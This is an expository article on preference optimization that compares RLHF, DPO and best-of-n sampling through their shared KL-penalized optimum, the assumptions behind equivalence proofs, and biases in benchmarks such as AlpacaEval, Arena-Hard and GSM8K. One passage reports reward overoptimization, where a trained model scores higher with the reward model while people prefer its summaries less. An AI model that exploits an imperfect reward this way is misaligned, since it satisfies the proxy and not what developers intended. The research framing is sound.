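# Do theoretical unifications of preference optimization predict which methods work in practice?

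## Preference training, best-of-n, and what counts as a correct prediction

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training that uses judgments about which of two responses is better. A model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not train it to answer questions reliably. Developers then run supervised fine-tuning, in which they collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and train the model to reproduce those responses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that this imitation does not distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from minor ones, such as an odd choice of synonym, and that it teaches the model to copy the poor examples in the data along with the good ones.

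Preference optimization uses comparisons between responses. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one; the prompt, responses and label form a preference pair. These comparisons are often easier to collect than expert answers. Developers use them mainly for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), direct preference optimization (DPO) and best-of-n sampling. Since 2023, a series of derivations has shown that these methods have the same objective, or nearly the same one. Developers choosing between the methods would like to know whether the derivations can also be used to predict which will work best. The choice still matters in practice. In *Lecture 6*, part of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists DPO in the recipes for Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3, two open models from late 2025. But he considers it a way to get a solid model, not the best one.

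### From preference pairs to an objective

Stiennon and colleagues gathered 64,832 preference pairs on summaries of Reddit posts. On a subset of comparisons, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a usable account of preference has to deal in probabilities. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response depends on the difference in scores:

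$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every response's score doesn't change these percentages. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of the theory, notes that the model cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), which real annotators do show.

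A reward model is a network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually start from the fine-tuned language model, add an output layer that produces a single number, and train the network to give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. The loss is −log σ(score of preferred − score of rejected), averaged over the pairs. The trained network can score responses that no annotator has seen.

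What remains is to turn scores into a better language model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

with the penalty, like the reward, averaged over prompts. Here π is the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses, and π_ref is the reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the two have come apart: draw responses from π, and average the logarithm of the ratio between their probability under π and under π_ref. It is zero when the models are identical. A large β holds the trained model close to the reference, and a small β lets it go further in search of reward.

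According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model's responses varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. They also showed why the second effect matters. As they relaxed the penalty, human raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This effect, called overoptimization, shows that the r in the formula is only an estimate, and that a perfect solution to the written objective can be a poor solution to the one the developer intended.

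### What each method takes in and returns

Classic RLHF starts with preference pairs, a supervised fine-tuned model and a set of prompts. It first fits a reward model to the pairs. Then, in a loop, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits the size of each update, adjusts the language model's weights. The loop takes a lot of memory and compute. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, count four models in memory at once, and Stiennon and colleagues spent about 320 GPU-days on reinforcement learning for a model of 6.7 billion parameters.

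DPO uses the same pairs and reference model and also returns a new language model, but it doesn't train a separate reward model or generate text during training. For each response in a pair, it computes an implicit reward, which is β times the log of the ratio between the trained model's and the reference model's probability of that response. It then applies the reward model's loss to these implicit rewards, which pushes the preferred response's ratio up relative to the rejected one's. Training requires only two models in memory. The justification for this method uses a closed-form expression for the optimum of the objective above.

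Best-of-n draws n responses to each prompt from a finished language model and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It leaves the language model's weights unchanged and requires extra computation every time it is used. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a version of it for arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, with a network trained to judge correctness as the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues used it as a baseline to test a reward model without the complications of PPO, and its gains on a dialogue task levelled off at 128 samples.

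### What the benchmarks reward besides quality

Researchers can rarely measure the objective itself, because nobody has the true reward. They use proxies instead, each of which rewards something other than quality.

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with baseline responses from GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, picks the better response in each pair, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. Response length strongly affects this score. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's score from 22.9% to 64.3% by asking it for detail instead of brevity. To correct for length, they fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate,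 which estimates the score the model would have had if its responses were as long as the baseline's. The same change of prompt raised this rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

Length control matters considerably for preference-trained models. A version of the small open model Mistral that combined DPO with best-of-16 led Claude 3 Opus by 34.9% to 29.0% on the raw score, but trailed it by 30.0% to 40.4% after length control. The controlled score is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports controlled win rates between 23% and 29% for a single DPO-trained model when only the length instruction varies. Dubois and colleagues also did not correct for the judge's known biases towards lists and towards its own output. A lead of two or three points for one loss function over another is therefore weak evidence that it is better.

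In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard by selecting 500 difficult prompts from 200,000 questions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models. GPT-4 Turbo compares each response with one from an older version of GPT-4 twice, with the order swapped the second time. The original score has no correction for length or style. Telling Llama-3.1-70B to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. When Li and colleagues controlled for length and formatting, the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the 41.7 the model scored without that instruction.

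*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) tested the judging more harshly by editing one model's responses. Reversing a key fact in every response cut the score by 13%, while compressing the responses cut it by 63% and making them sarcastic cut it by 96%. The judge's style marks also had a correlation of 0.999 with its overall verdict, though this is weaker evidence than the edits because one judge gave both marks together. Presentation influences human voters too, so a judge that faithfully imitates their votes will pick up the same preference. When LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, adjusted its rankings for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

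The Reddit TL;DR task ("too long; didn't read") asks for a short summary of a post, and the score is the share of comparisons in which a judge picks the model's summary over the one the post's author wrote. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens, to limit the influence of length. Even so, length accounted for about a third of the advantage of their larger feedback-trained model over its supervised counterpart. Their judges were people. Rafailov and colleagues put GPT-4 in that role, and the practice persists, for instance in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026). They also checked GPT-4 against human raters, with each method's summaries set against those of PPO at temperature 0 (temperature controls the randomness of sampling, and 0 means none):

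| Win rate against PPO at temperature 0 | DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, prompt that also asks about conciseness | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |

DPO loses to PPO with the simple prompt and wins with the conciseness prompt. Rafailov and colleagues had a fair reason to adopt the conciseness prompt, since it tracked the human raters better, but the central comparison of their paper still depends on one line of instructions to the judge. The choice of judge can have the same effect. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025), PPO and a rival reinforcement learning algorithm, ReMax, swap places on TL;DR depending on whether GPT-4 or a smaller reward model decides, for both language models tested. GPT-4 separates them by less than a point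 each time, so its comparison may be a tie.

GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems from Cobbe and colleagues, needs no judge because a program extracts the final number from each response and checks that it exactly matches the answer key. But the score also depends heavily on the format of the response. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored one frozen set of outputs with three extraction rules and obtained accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%. Raising the cap on response length from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the same model's accuracy from 51.55% to 93.18%, so a training method that makes a model wordier can lower its score just because more responses exceed the cap.

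The rule used to extract answers can change which model scores higher. *vSkipper* (2026) describes a modified model that scored 5.53 points below its base model under the standard "last number" rule and 5.31 points above it under the standard strict rule. The modified model sometimes added a confidence figure after its answer, which the "last number" rule extracted instead, while the base model often broke the format that the strict rule requires. *zip2zip++* (2026) reports that one uncompressed model scores 37% under a strict rule and 75% under a flexible one. It attributes the gap to formatting but acknowledges that keeping to a format is part of following instructions, so such losses are not pure noise. GSM8K also measures arithmetic, which the annotators who labeled a set of preference pairs may never have considered.

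### Three kinds of claim and four verdicts

Some theorems show that two methods share an optimum, meaning that both would produce the same model given unlimited data and perfect training. Others rank one method above another unconditionally, and in a third group the ranking depends on a stated condition. Raheja and Pochhi restate a conditional result that methods trained on a fixed set of responses need broader data than methods that generate new responses during training. Conditional claims are the easiest to test well, because an experimenter can vary the condition and check whether the gap between the methods changes as predicted.

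A theorem showing that two methods share an optimum can, by itself, predict only a tie. If both methods reach the optimum, they produce the same distribution over responses, so every benchmark, even a biased one, must score them equally apart from sampling noise. If one or both stop short, either may finish ahead, because the theorem does not determine how close each method gets with a given dataset, network and number of training steps. The tie also requires the same reward, reference model and β. A run with a smaller β may get more reward simply because it moved further from the reference model.

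For that reason, Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence in their most controlled experiment, where the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. By their derivation, the two methods optimize the same objective, so the gap most likely came from how well each algorithm optimized it, which can't be predicted from the derivation.

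A result can relate to a theory in four ways. The theory *predicted it in advance* if a published statement implied the ranking of the methods, or the condition that determines the ranking, before anyone ran the experiment. The theory *explained it afterwards* if the experiment came first and theorists then found assumptions that imply the outcome. Such an explanation may be correct, but it has not yet been tested on new results. Raheja and Pochhi call their taxonomy "predictive", although much of it accounts for failures that earlier papers had already reported. Whether a result was predicted depends on the dates of the underlying theorem and the experiment.

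A result *contradicted* the theory if the experiment met the theory's assumptions about as well as practice allows, but the methods ranked differently than the theory implied, by more than noise and the benchmark's known biases could explain. The theory did *not address* the result if it implied no ranking for that case, perhaps because it concerned only an optimum that no run reached, or because the benchmark measured something the theory doesn't cover, such as answer format.

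Shared-optimum theorems do not cover ordinary training on finite data, so a gap between DPO and PPO after such training does not refute them. The gap does contradict the forecast, which people often attach to these theorems, that the two methods will perform alike in practice. A tie is only weak support for that forecast, because an imprecise benchmark can produce a tie even when the methods differ. Feuer and colleagues put the 95% confidence intervals on Arena-Hard at up to 4% for middling scores, and a score near 50% on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K has a sampling error of almost three points either way.

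## How RLHF and DPO come to share one optimum

Rafailov and colleagues argue that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal model. Their argument starts from the KL-penalized objective and takes four steps of algebra, drawn partly from earlier work on reinforcement learning. The steps depend on several assumptions, and if the two methods differ in practice, at least one of those assumptions does not hold.

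### The best model for a known reward

Take a single prompt x and suppose, for now, that the reward r(x, y) of every response is known. The objective asks for the distribution π with the highest average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns this into a search for the lowest average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right]$$

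This would be a KL divergence between π and the denominator, except that the denominator's values don't sum to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, Z(x), produces a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π‖π\*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. The same algebra shows that any other model scores exactly β KL(π‖π\*) below the best attainable value, β log Z(x).

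Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses and that β = 1:

| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reference probability × exp(reward) | 0.500 | 0.815 | 1.478 |
| Optimal probability | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| Implicit reward at the optimum | −1.027 | −0.027 | 0.973 |

The products in the third row add up to Z = 2.793, and dividing each product by Z gives the optimal probabilities. A model that always answered C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.61, for a total of 0.39. The reference model has no penalty and scores 0.70, while the optimum scores 1.03.

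Even with perfect knowledge of the rewards, the optimal model gives the worst response 18% of the time. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) criticizes the objective for this reason. As data accumulate, a developer should rely less on the reference model, but shrinking β to zero produces a model that always gives the same response. This criticism is about whether the shared optimum is worth reaching, and it applies equally to both methods.

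The derivation also optimizes over every possible distribution, including ones that no network can produce. *Beyond RLHF* calls this the "all-policy" assumption and considers it unrealistic. (A policy here is a model seen as a distribution over responses.) Training can therefore reach π\* only if π\* is among the distributions the network can represent, a condition called realizability. The reference model must also give every response a positive probability, because no reward can raise a probability of zero.

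Developers cannot compute π\* and sample from it directly, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^235 responses of 50 tokens. PPO avoids the sum by sampling responses and updating the model towards π\* in small steps.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues avoided it by solving the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

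$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the example, all three implicit rewards are lower than the true rewards by the same amount, log Z = 1.027. B's implicit reward therefore exceeds A's by exactly 1, and C's exceeds B's by exactly 1, just as the true rewards do.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only differences in reward, so this shared amount cancels:

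$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

This expression requires neither a sum over responses nor a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the change of variables loses no generality. In each set of reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt, exactly one has the form β log(π/π_ref). The cancellation also works for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings.

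This step depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call this assumption unreasonable for data pooled across many raters, although they use it for most of their analysis. If it is false, RLHF is affected as well as DPO, because its reward model is trained with the same loss. Real preferences that violate Bradley-Terry could therefore make both methods worse than some third method without making either one worse than the other.

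The last step replaces the unknown π\* with the model in training, π_θ, and adjusts that model to make the observed labels as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

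In Lambert's lecture it takes four lines of code.

The labels on A and B show why the minimum lies at π\*. Their rewards differ by 1, so annotators prefer B 73% of the time. A logarithmic loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual frequency, which here means an implicit reward gap of exactly 1. The 27% of labels that favour A keep the gap from growing further. Comparisons of B with C set the other gap to 1 in the same way. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the two gaps fix them at 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. DPO therefore reaches RLHF's optimum without using a reward model or computing Z.

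This argument assumes that a chain of comparisons connects all the responses that matter, though the data needn't include every pair. If annotators compared only A with B, the loss would fix the ratio of B's probability to A's at 1.63 but leave C's probability undetermined. A model with probabilities of 0.038, 0.062 and 0.900 for A, B and C would have the same loss as the true optimum. Real datasets leave out most responses, and the pairs often come from a model other than the reference. For their summarization experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used pairs sampled from one fine-tuned model and used another, similarly trained model as the reference.

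The equivalence also assumes that the loss has an optimum and that training reaches it exactly. With unlimited labels, the optimum exists. But if a dataset contains only one label preferring B to C, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards widens, and no finite gap minimizes it. According to *Beyond RLHF*, Fisch and colleagues proved that DPO may converge to a degenerate distribution. A reward model fitted to one label per pair has the same problem, so in both methods the result depends on when training stops and what else limits the gap.

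### A condition the derivation does not need

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that the shared optimum requires a further condition. According to their theorem, the two objectives are equivalent if and only if π\* gives the preferred response in every pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition can easily fail. With β = 4 instead of 1, the optimum in the example becomes 0.412, 0.317 and 0.271. The response with the highest reward is then the least likely, because the stronger penalty keeps the model close to a reference that favoured A.

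The derivation still holds in this case, because the equation linking reward differences to log-ratios applies to any reference model with positive probabilities, whichever response π\* ranks first. Given unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, DPO with β = 4 stops when the implicit rewards of A and B differ by 1, which happens at the same 0.412 and 0.317. Yang and colleagues describe DPO as maximizing the preferred response's advantage relative to the reference model. That description fits a dataset in which each pair always gets the same label, but not the derivation's setting, where annotators sometimes choose the worse response.

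Their paper does identify a real weakness in DPO. A model can reduce the DPO loss while still favouring rejected responses. They acknowledge that the RLHF optimum can also favour rejected responses, but regard that as the right balance between reward and penalty. They also show that DPO's gradients shrink as the model improves on the reference, so training may get stuck before it corrects the ranking. This affects whether training reaches the optimum, so it bears on the assumption of exact optimization.

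### Two routes from the same data

Swamy and colleagues derive the shared optimum by a different argument, which doesn't require the preferences to come from any true reward. They describe both methods as projections, meaning that each finds the available model closest to some target, as measured by a KL divergence. KL divergence is asymmetric, so the direction matters. A forward KL projection averages over the data and penalizes a model for giving low probability to responses in the data. A reverse KL projection averages over the model's own outputs and penalizes it for producing outputs that are unlikely under the target.

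DPO makes one forward projection, from the preference data directly onto the set of policies. RLHF first makes a forward projection from the data onto the set of reward models, then a reverse projection from the fitted reward's optimal distribution onto the set of policies. Swamy and colleagues asked what the intermediate reward model could add.

Their first theorem leaves out the reference model and replaces the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output. It assumes exact optimization and that the available reward functions are the same as the functions log π(y|x) that the available policies define. Fitting a reward model then means minimizing the same loss over the same functions as fitting a policy directly, so the fitted reward is log π̂, where π̂ is the directly fitted policy. With the entropy bonus, the best policy for a reward is proportional to exp(reward). For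 the reward log π̂, that policy is π̂, so the reinforcement learning stage returns the policy that direct fitting by maximum likelihood had already found.

The second theorem restores the reference model and shows that RLHF and DPO have the same optimum. This optimum is now proportional to the directly fitted policy multiplied by the reference model. In the three-response example, direct fitting gives 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Multiplying by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529, as before. A network may be able to represent both distributions but not their product, so the theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the network can represent the best of all possible policies both with and without the reference model.

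Realizability is unnecessary if the reward and policy classes match more strictly. When the available reward functions are exactly those of the form β log(π/π_ref), the reward that RLHF fits is DPO's implicit reward, and its optimum is the DPO model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) therefore finds that the two methods tie when their classes match, even if neither class contains the truth.

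In practice, reward models only approximate either kind of matching, even when developers start them from the same checkpoint as the policy. Sometimes the two models differ greatly in size. Shi and colleagues cite a 2022 system that trained a 175-billion-parameter policy against a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

Neither theorem requires data with good coverage. If the data compares only responses A and B, the reward model's score for a third response C is as arbitrary as DPO's probability for C. When many solutions fit the data equally well, the two methods share the same set of solutions, but each algorithm may find a different one. Theorems on coverage concern this difference, since PPO applies its penalty to responses the model generates, while DPO constrains the model only through responses in the dataset.

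A reward model is computed from the preference data, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it cannot contain more information about human preferences than the data does. Responses sampled during training add no human judgments either, because the reward model scores them. Swamy and colleagues conclude that passing through a reward model can only lose information. But the inequality limits what an ideal learner could extract, and doesn't show how much a particular network will learn from a given number of examples. A network may still learn more easily from a summary of the data that discards some information.

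### When the network cannot represent the optimum

If realizability holds and the pairs connect all the responses, the mix of pairs in the data doesn't affect DPO's optimum, because one policy, π\*, minimizes the loss on every pair. Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, dispute that DPO's target is π\*. The corresponding loss in their framework draws its pairs from the model being trained, whereas DPO draws them from a fixed dataset, but under all the assumptions above this difference doesn't change the optimum.

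Without realizability, there may be no available policy that fits every pair, in which case DPO has to compromise. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) proved that DPO weights each kind of pair by how often it occurs in the data. They also constructed a case in which this compromise makes the model worse, even with unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry perfectly.

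Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. The trained model has a single parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It can make the first response more likely only by making the second, the best one, less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets βθ close to 1 to match the difference in their rewards. This lowers the probability of the best response, and with a large β, the case Gopalan and colleagues analyze, the trained model's average reward drops below the reference model's.

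RLHF with an accurate reward model would lower θ instead, because its objective includes the rewards of all three responses. The trained model's average reward can't fall below the reference model's, since θ can always stay at zero, where there is no penalty.

This deliberately extreme example needs a one-parameter network and very lopsided data. If the data had equal numbers of all three comparisons, the DPO loss would also push θ in the right direction. The example still shows that enough clean data doesn't guarantee a tie between RLHF and DPO. How much this matters for networks with billions of parameters is an empirical question.

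### The prediction

The assumptions enter at different points, and different kinds of evidence test them:

| Assumption | Where it enters | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry preferences | Cancelling Z(x) | Circular preferences among annotators; results for losses that do not use Bradley-Terry |
| Matching classes | Replacing the reward model with the policy | Comparisons that vary the size of the reward model and the policy |
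| Realizability | Treating π\* as a model the network can become | The counterexample of Gopalan and colleagues; experiments with restricted networks |
| Exact optimization | Treating the trained model as the minimizer of its loss | Response probabilities tracked during training; results at different stopping points |
| Support of the data | Recovering π\* from the labels | Theorems on coverage; comparisons of offline and online training |

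If all of these conditions hold, PPO-style RLHF and DPO should perform equally well. A fair test needs the same reference model, β and preference pairs for both methods, and a reward model built from the same network as the policy.

Two further arguments in the same papers favour DPO if the two methods perform differently. One is the claim that a reward model can only lose information. The other comes from Rafailov and colleagues, who observed that β log Z(x) serves as a baseline for the reward. Omitting this term doesn't change RLHF's optimum but can make PPO's updates noisy, and estimating it is difficult, whereas DPO needs no baseline.

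*Beyond RLHF*, by contrast, gives a better guarantee for an objective resembling RLHF than for one resembling DPO. It offers this result as an explanation for a gap that experiments had already found, so the result isn't an advance prediction. The guarantees are also upper bounds on error, and the method with the looser bound may still have the smaller error. Swamy and colleagues tested their own theorems on summarization, using DPO's loss for both methods, and the method that used a reward model and fresh samples performed better.

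## How best-of-n fits the same objective, and whether it behaves as predicted

Best-of-n has no β or loss function, so its connection to RLHF and DPO is less obvious. Like π\*, the optimum that RLHF and DPO share, the distribution of best-of-n responses is the reference model with probability shifted towards higher-reward responses. The two shifts follow different formulas, and how much the difference matters depends on what a developer measures.

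### The distribution of the winning response

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than response y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The chance that all n draws score no higher than y is F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that they all score strictly lower leaves the cases in which y itself wins:

$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x)=F(y\mid x)^n-F^{-}(y\mid x)^n$$

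*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) derives this for any model with finitely many responses and no ties in reward.

In the three-response example, A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, so F is 0.5, 0.8 and 1. With n = 4, best-of-n returns A only if all four draws are A, which happens with probability 0.5⁴ = 0.063. It returns B with probability 0.8⁴ − 0.5⁴ = 0.347 and C with the remaining probability of 0.590. The mean reward rises from 0.70 to 1.53.

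Only the order of the rewards affects this result. If C's reward were 200 instead of 2, best-of-4 would return C just as often, while the KL-penalized optimum with β = 1 would return C almost every time.

Best-of-n's win rate against the reference model follows from symmetry. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses from the reference model, using n for best-of-n and the remaining one as its opponent. If rewards are continuous, so that ties never happen, each response is equally likely to be the best, and best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). That is 80% for n = 4 and 99.2% for n = 128. Returns diminish quickly even with a perfect reward model, and going from 64 samples to 128 adds only 0.8 points. Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper limit when ties count as half a win. Best-of-4 reaches 77.3% in the example because two draws are often the same response. All of these figures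 use the same reward model to select the response and to judge the comparison, and a human judge may disagree with it.

The KL divergence also has a simple form when rewards are continuous. Let u be a response's percentile, meaning the share of the reference model's responses that score below it. Under the reference model, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of n uniform draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n makes a response at percentile u more likely by exactly that factor. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor:

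$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

since log u averages −1/n among the winners. The result is 0.64 for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. Best-of-n therefore stays close to the reference model unless n is enormous.

### Why the KL formula is an upper bound

Stiennon and colleagues and many later researchers used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues disproved this with a model that has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better response almost every time, so the KL divergence approaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit.

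The error comes from treating rewards as continuous when responses are discrete. In the three-response example, C occupies every percentile from 0.8 to 1. The continuous formula includes divergence from best-of-4 favouring percentiles near 1 over those near 0.8, but every draw in that range is the same response. Merging outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence (the data processing inequality again), so the formula gives an upper bound. For best-of-4, the bound is 0.64 and the actual divergence is 0.56.

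For long responses, the ceiling is nearly exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that if no response has a probability above δ, the gap between the ceiling and the true divergence is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice. The gap becomes large when n times the probability of the best response is well above one. When they asked Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, for the capital of France, the formula was already loose at around 20 samples. Because the formula is a ceiling, published plots that use it understate how much best-of-n gains for its divergence and never overstate it.

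### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

For continuous rewards, RLHF's optimum multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β)/Z, while best-of-n multiplies it by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the response's reward percentile under the reference model, from 0 to 1. Since uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) log u), best-of-n is the optimum of a KL-penalized objective with reward log u and β = 1/(n − 1). In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) describe best-of-n as RLHF after a transformation of the reward that keeps the order of the responses.

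Gui and colleagues then asked which transformation gives the highest win rate for a given divergence. A response's chance of beating the reference model is its percentile u, so RLHF's optimal policy with u as the reward gives the highest win rate. Best-of-n uses log u instead. Near the top of the ranking, where most winners are, log u is almost the same as u − 1, and subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the optimal policy. The two policies should therefore perform almost equally, and the calculations show that they do. The gap is widest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the best possible policy at the same divergence wins 67.6%.

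The three-response example is far from continuous, but the results are still close:

| | A | B | C | KL | Mean reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.700 | 50.0% |
| Best-of-4 | 0.063 | 0.347 | 0.590 | 0.56 | 1.528 | 77.3% |
| Optimum for reward (β = 0.72) | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.653 | 0.56 | 1.550 | 77.2% |
| Optimum for win rate | 0.079 | 0.297 | 0.623 | 0.56 | 1.544 | 77.4% |

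Best-of-4 gets 97% of the reward gain available at its KL divergence, and its win rate is slightly higher than that of the reward-optimal policy. The two policies still differ noticeably in their response probabilities. The reward-optimal policy returns the worst response 10% of the time, compared with 6% for best-of-4. The KL estimate also affects how far best-of-4 appears to be from the optimum. The formula gives a divergence of 0.64, where the best attainable reward is 1.60, so a researcher relying on it would think best-of-4 fell short by 0.075 when the true shortfall is 0.022.

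This argument ignores how far apart the rewards are, so it doesn't ensure that best-of-n does well on average reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves a result for reward under much stronger conditions. It assumes that the model draws each token independently of the others, that a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, and that the divergence allowed is a fixed amount δ per token. With n = exp(mδ) samples for responses of m tokens, the divergence between best-of-n and the KL-constrained optimum, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

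That number of samples is rarely practical. With δ = 0.1, a response of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples and one of 500 tokens needs more than 10²¹. Dividing by m also weakens the conclusion, because the total divergence between the two distributions may still grow, though more slowly than the length. Small numerical checks gave better results than the theorem guarantees. For randomly generated models and rewards with more than 1,000 possible outcomes, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues found that the divergence stayed at or below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, it stayed below 0.5.

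The least realistic of these assumptions is that tokens are independent. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) replaces it with a Markov process, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and uses rewards that add up over neighbouring contexts. The limit and the exponential number of samples stay the same. The paper also shows that, for a single draw, the two distributions are identical only if the reward is a linear function of log u, the inverse of the transformation above, which is possible only with continuous rewards. For a uniform model with d responses and that same reward function, the divergence between the two distributions shrinks in proportion to 1/d².

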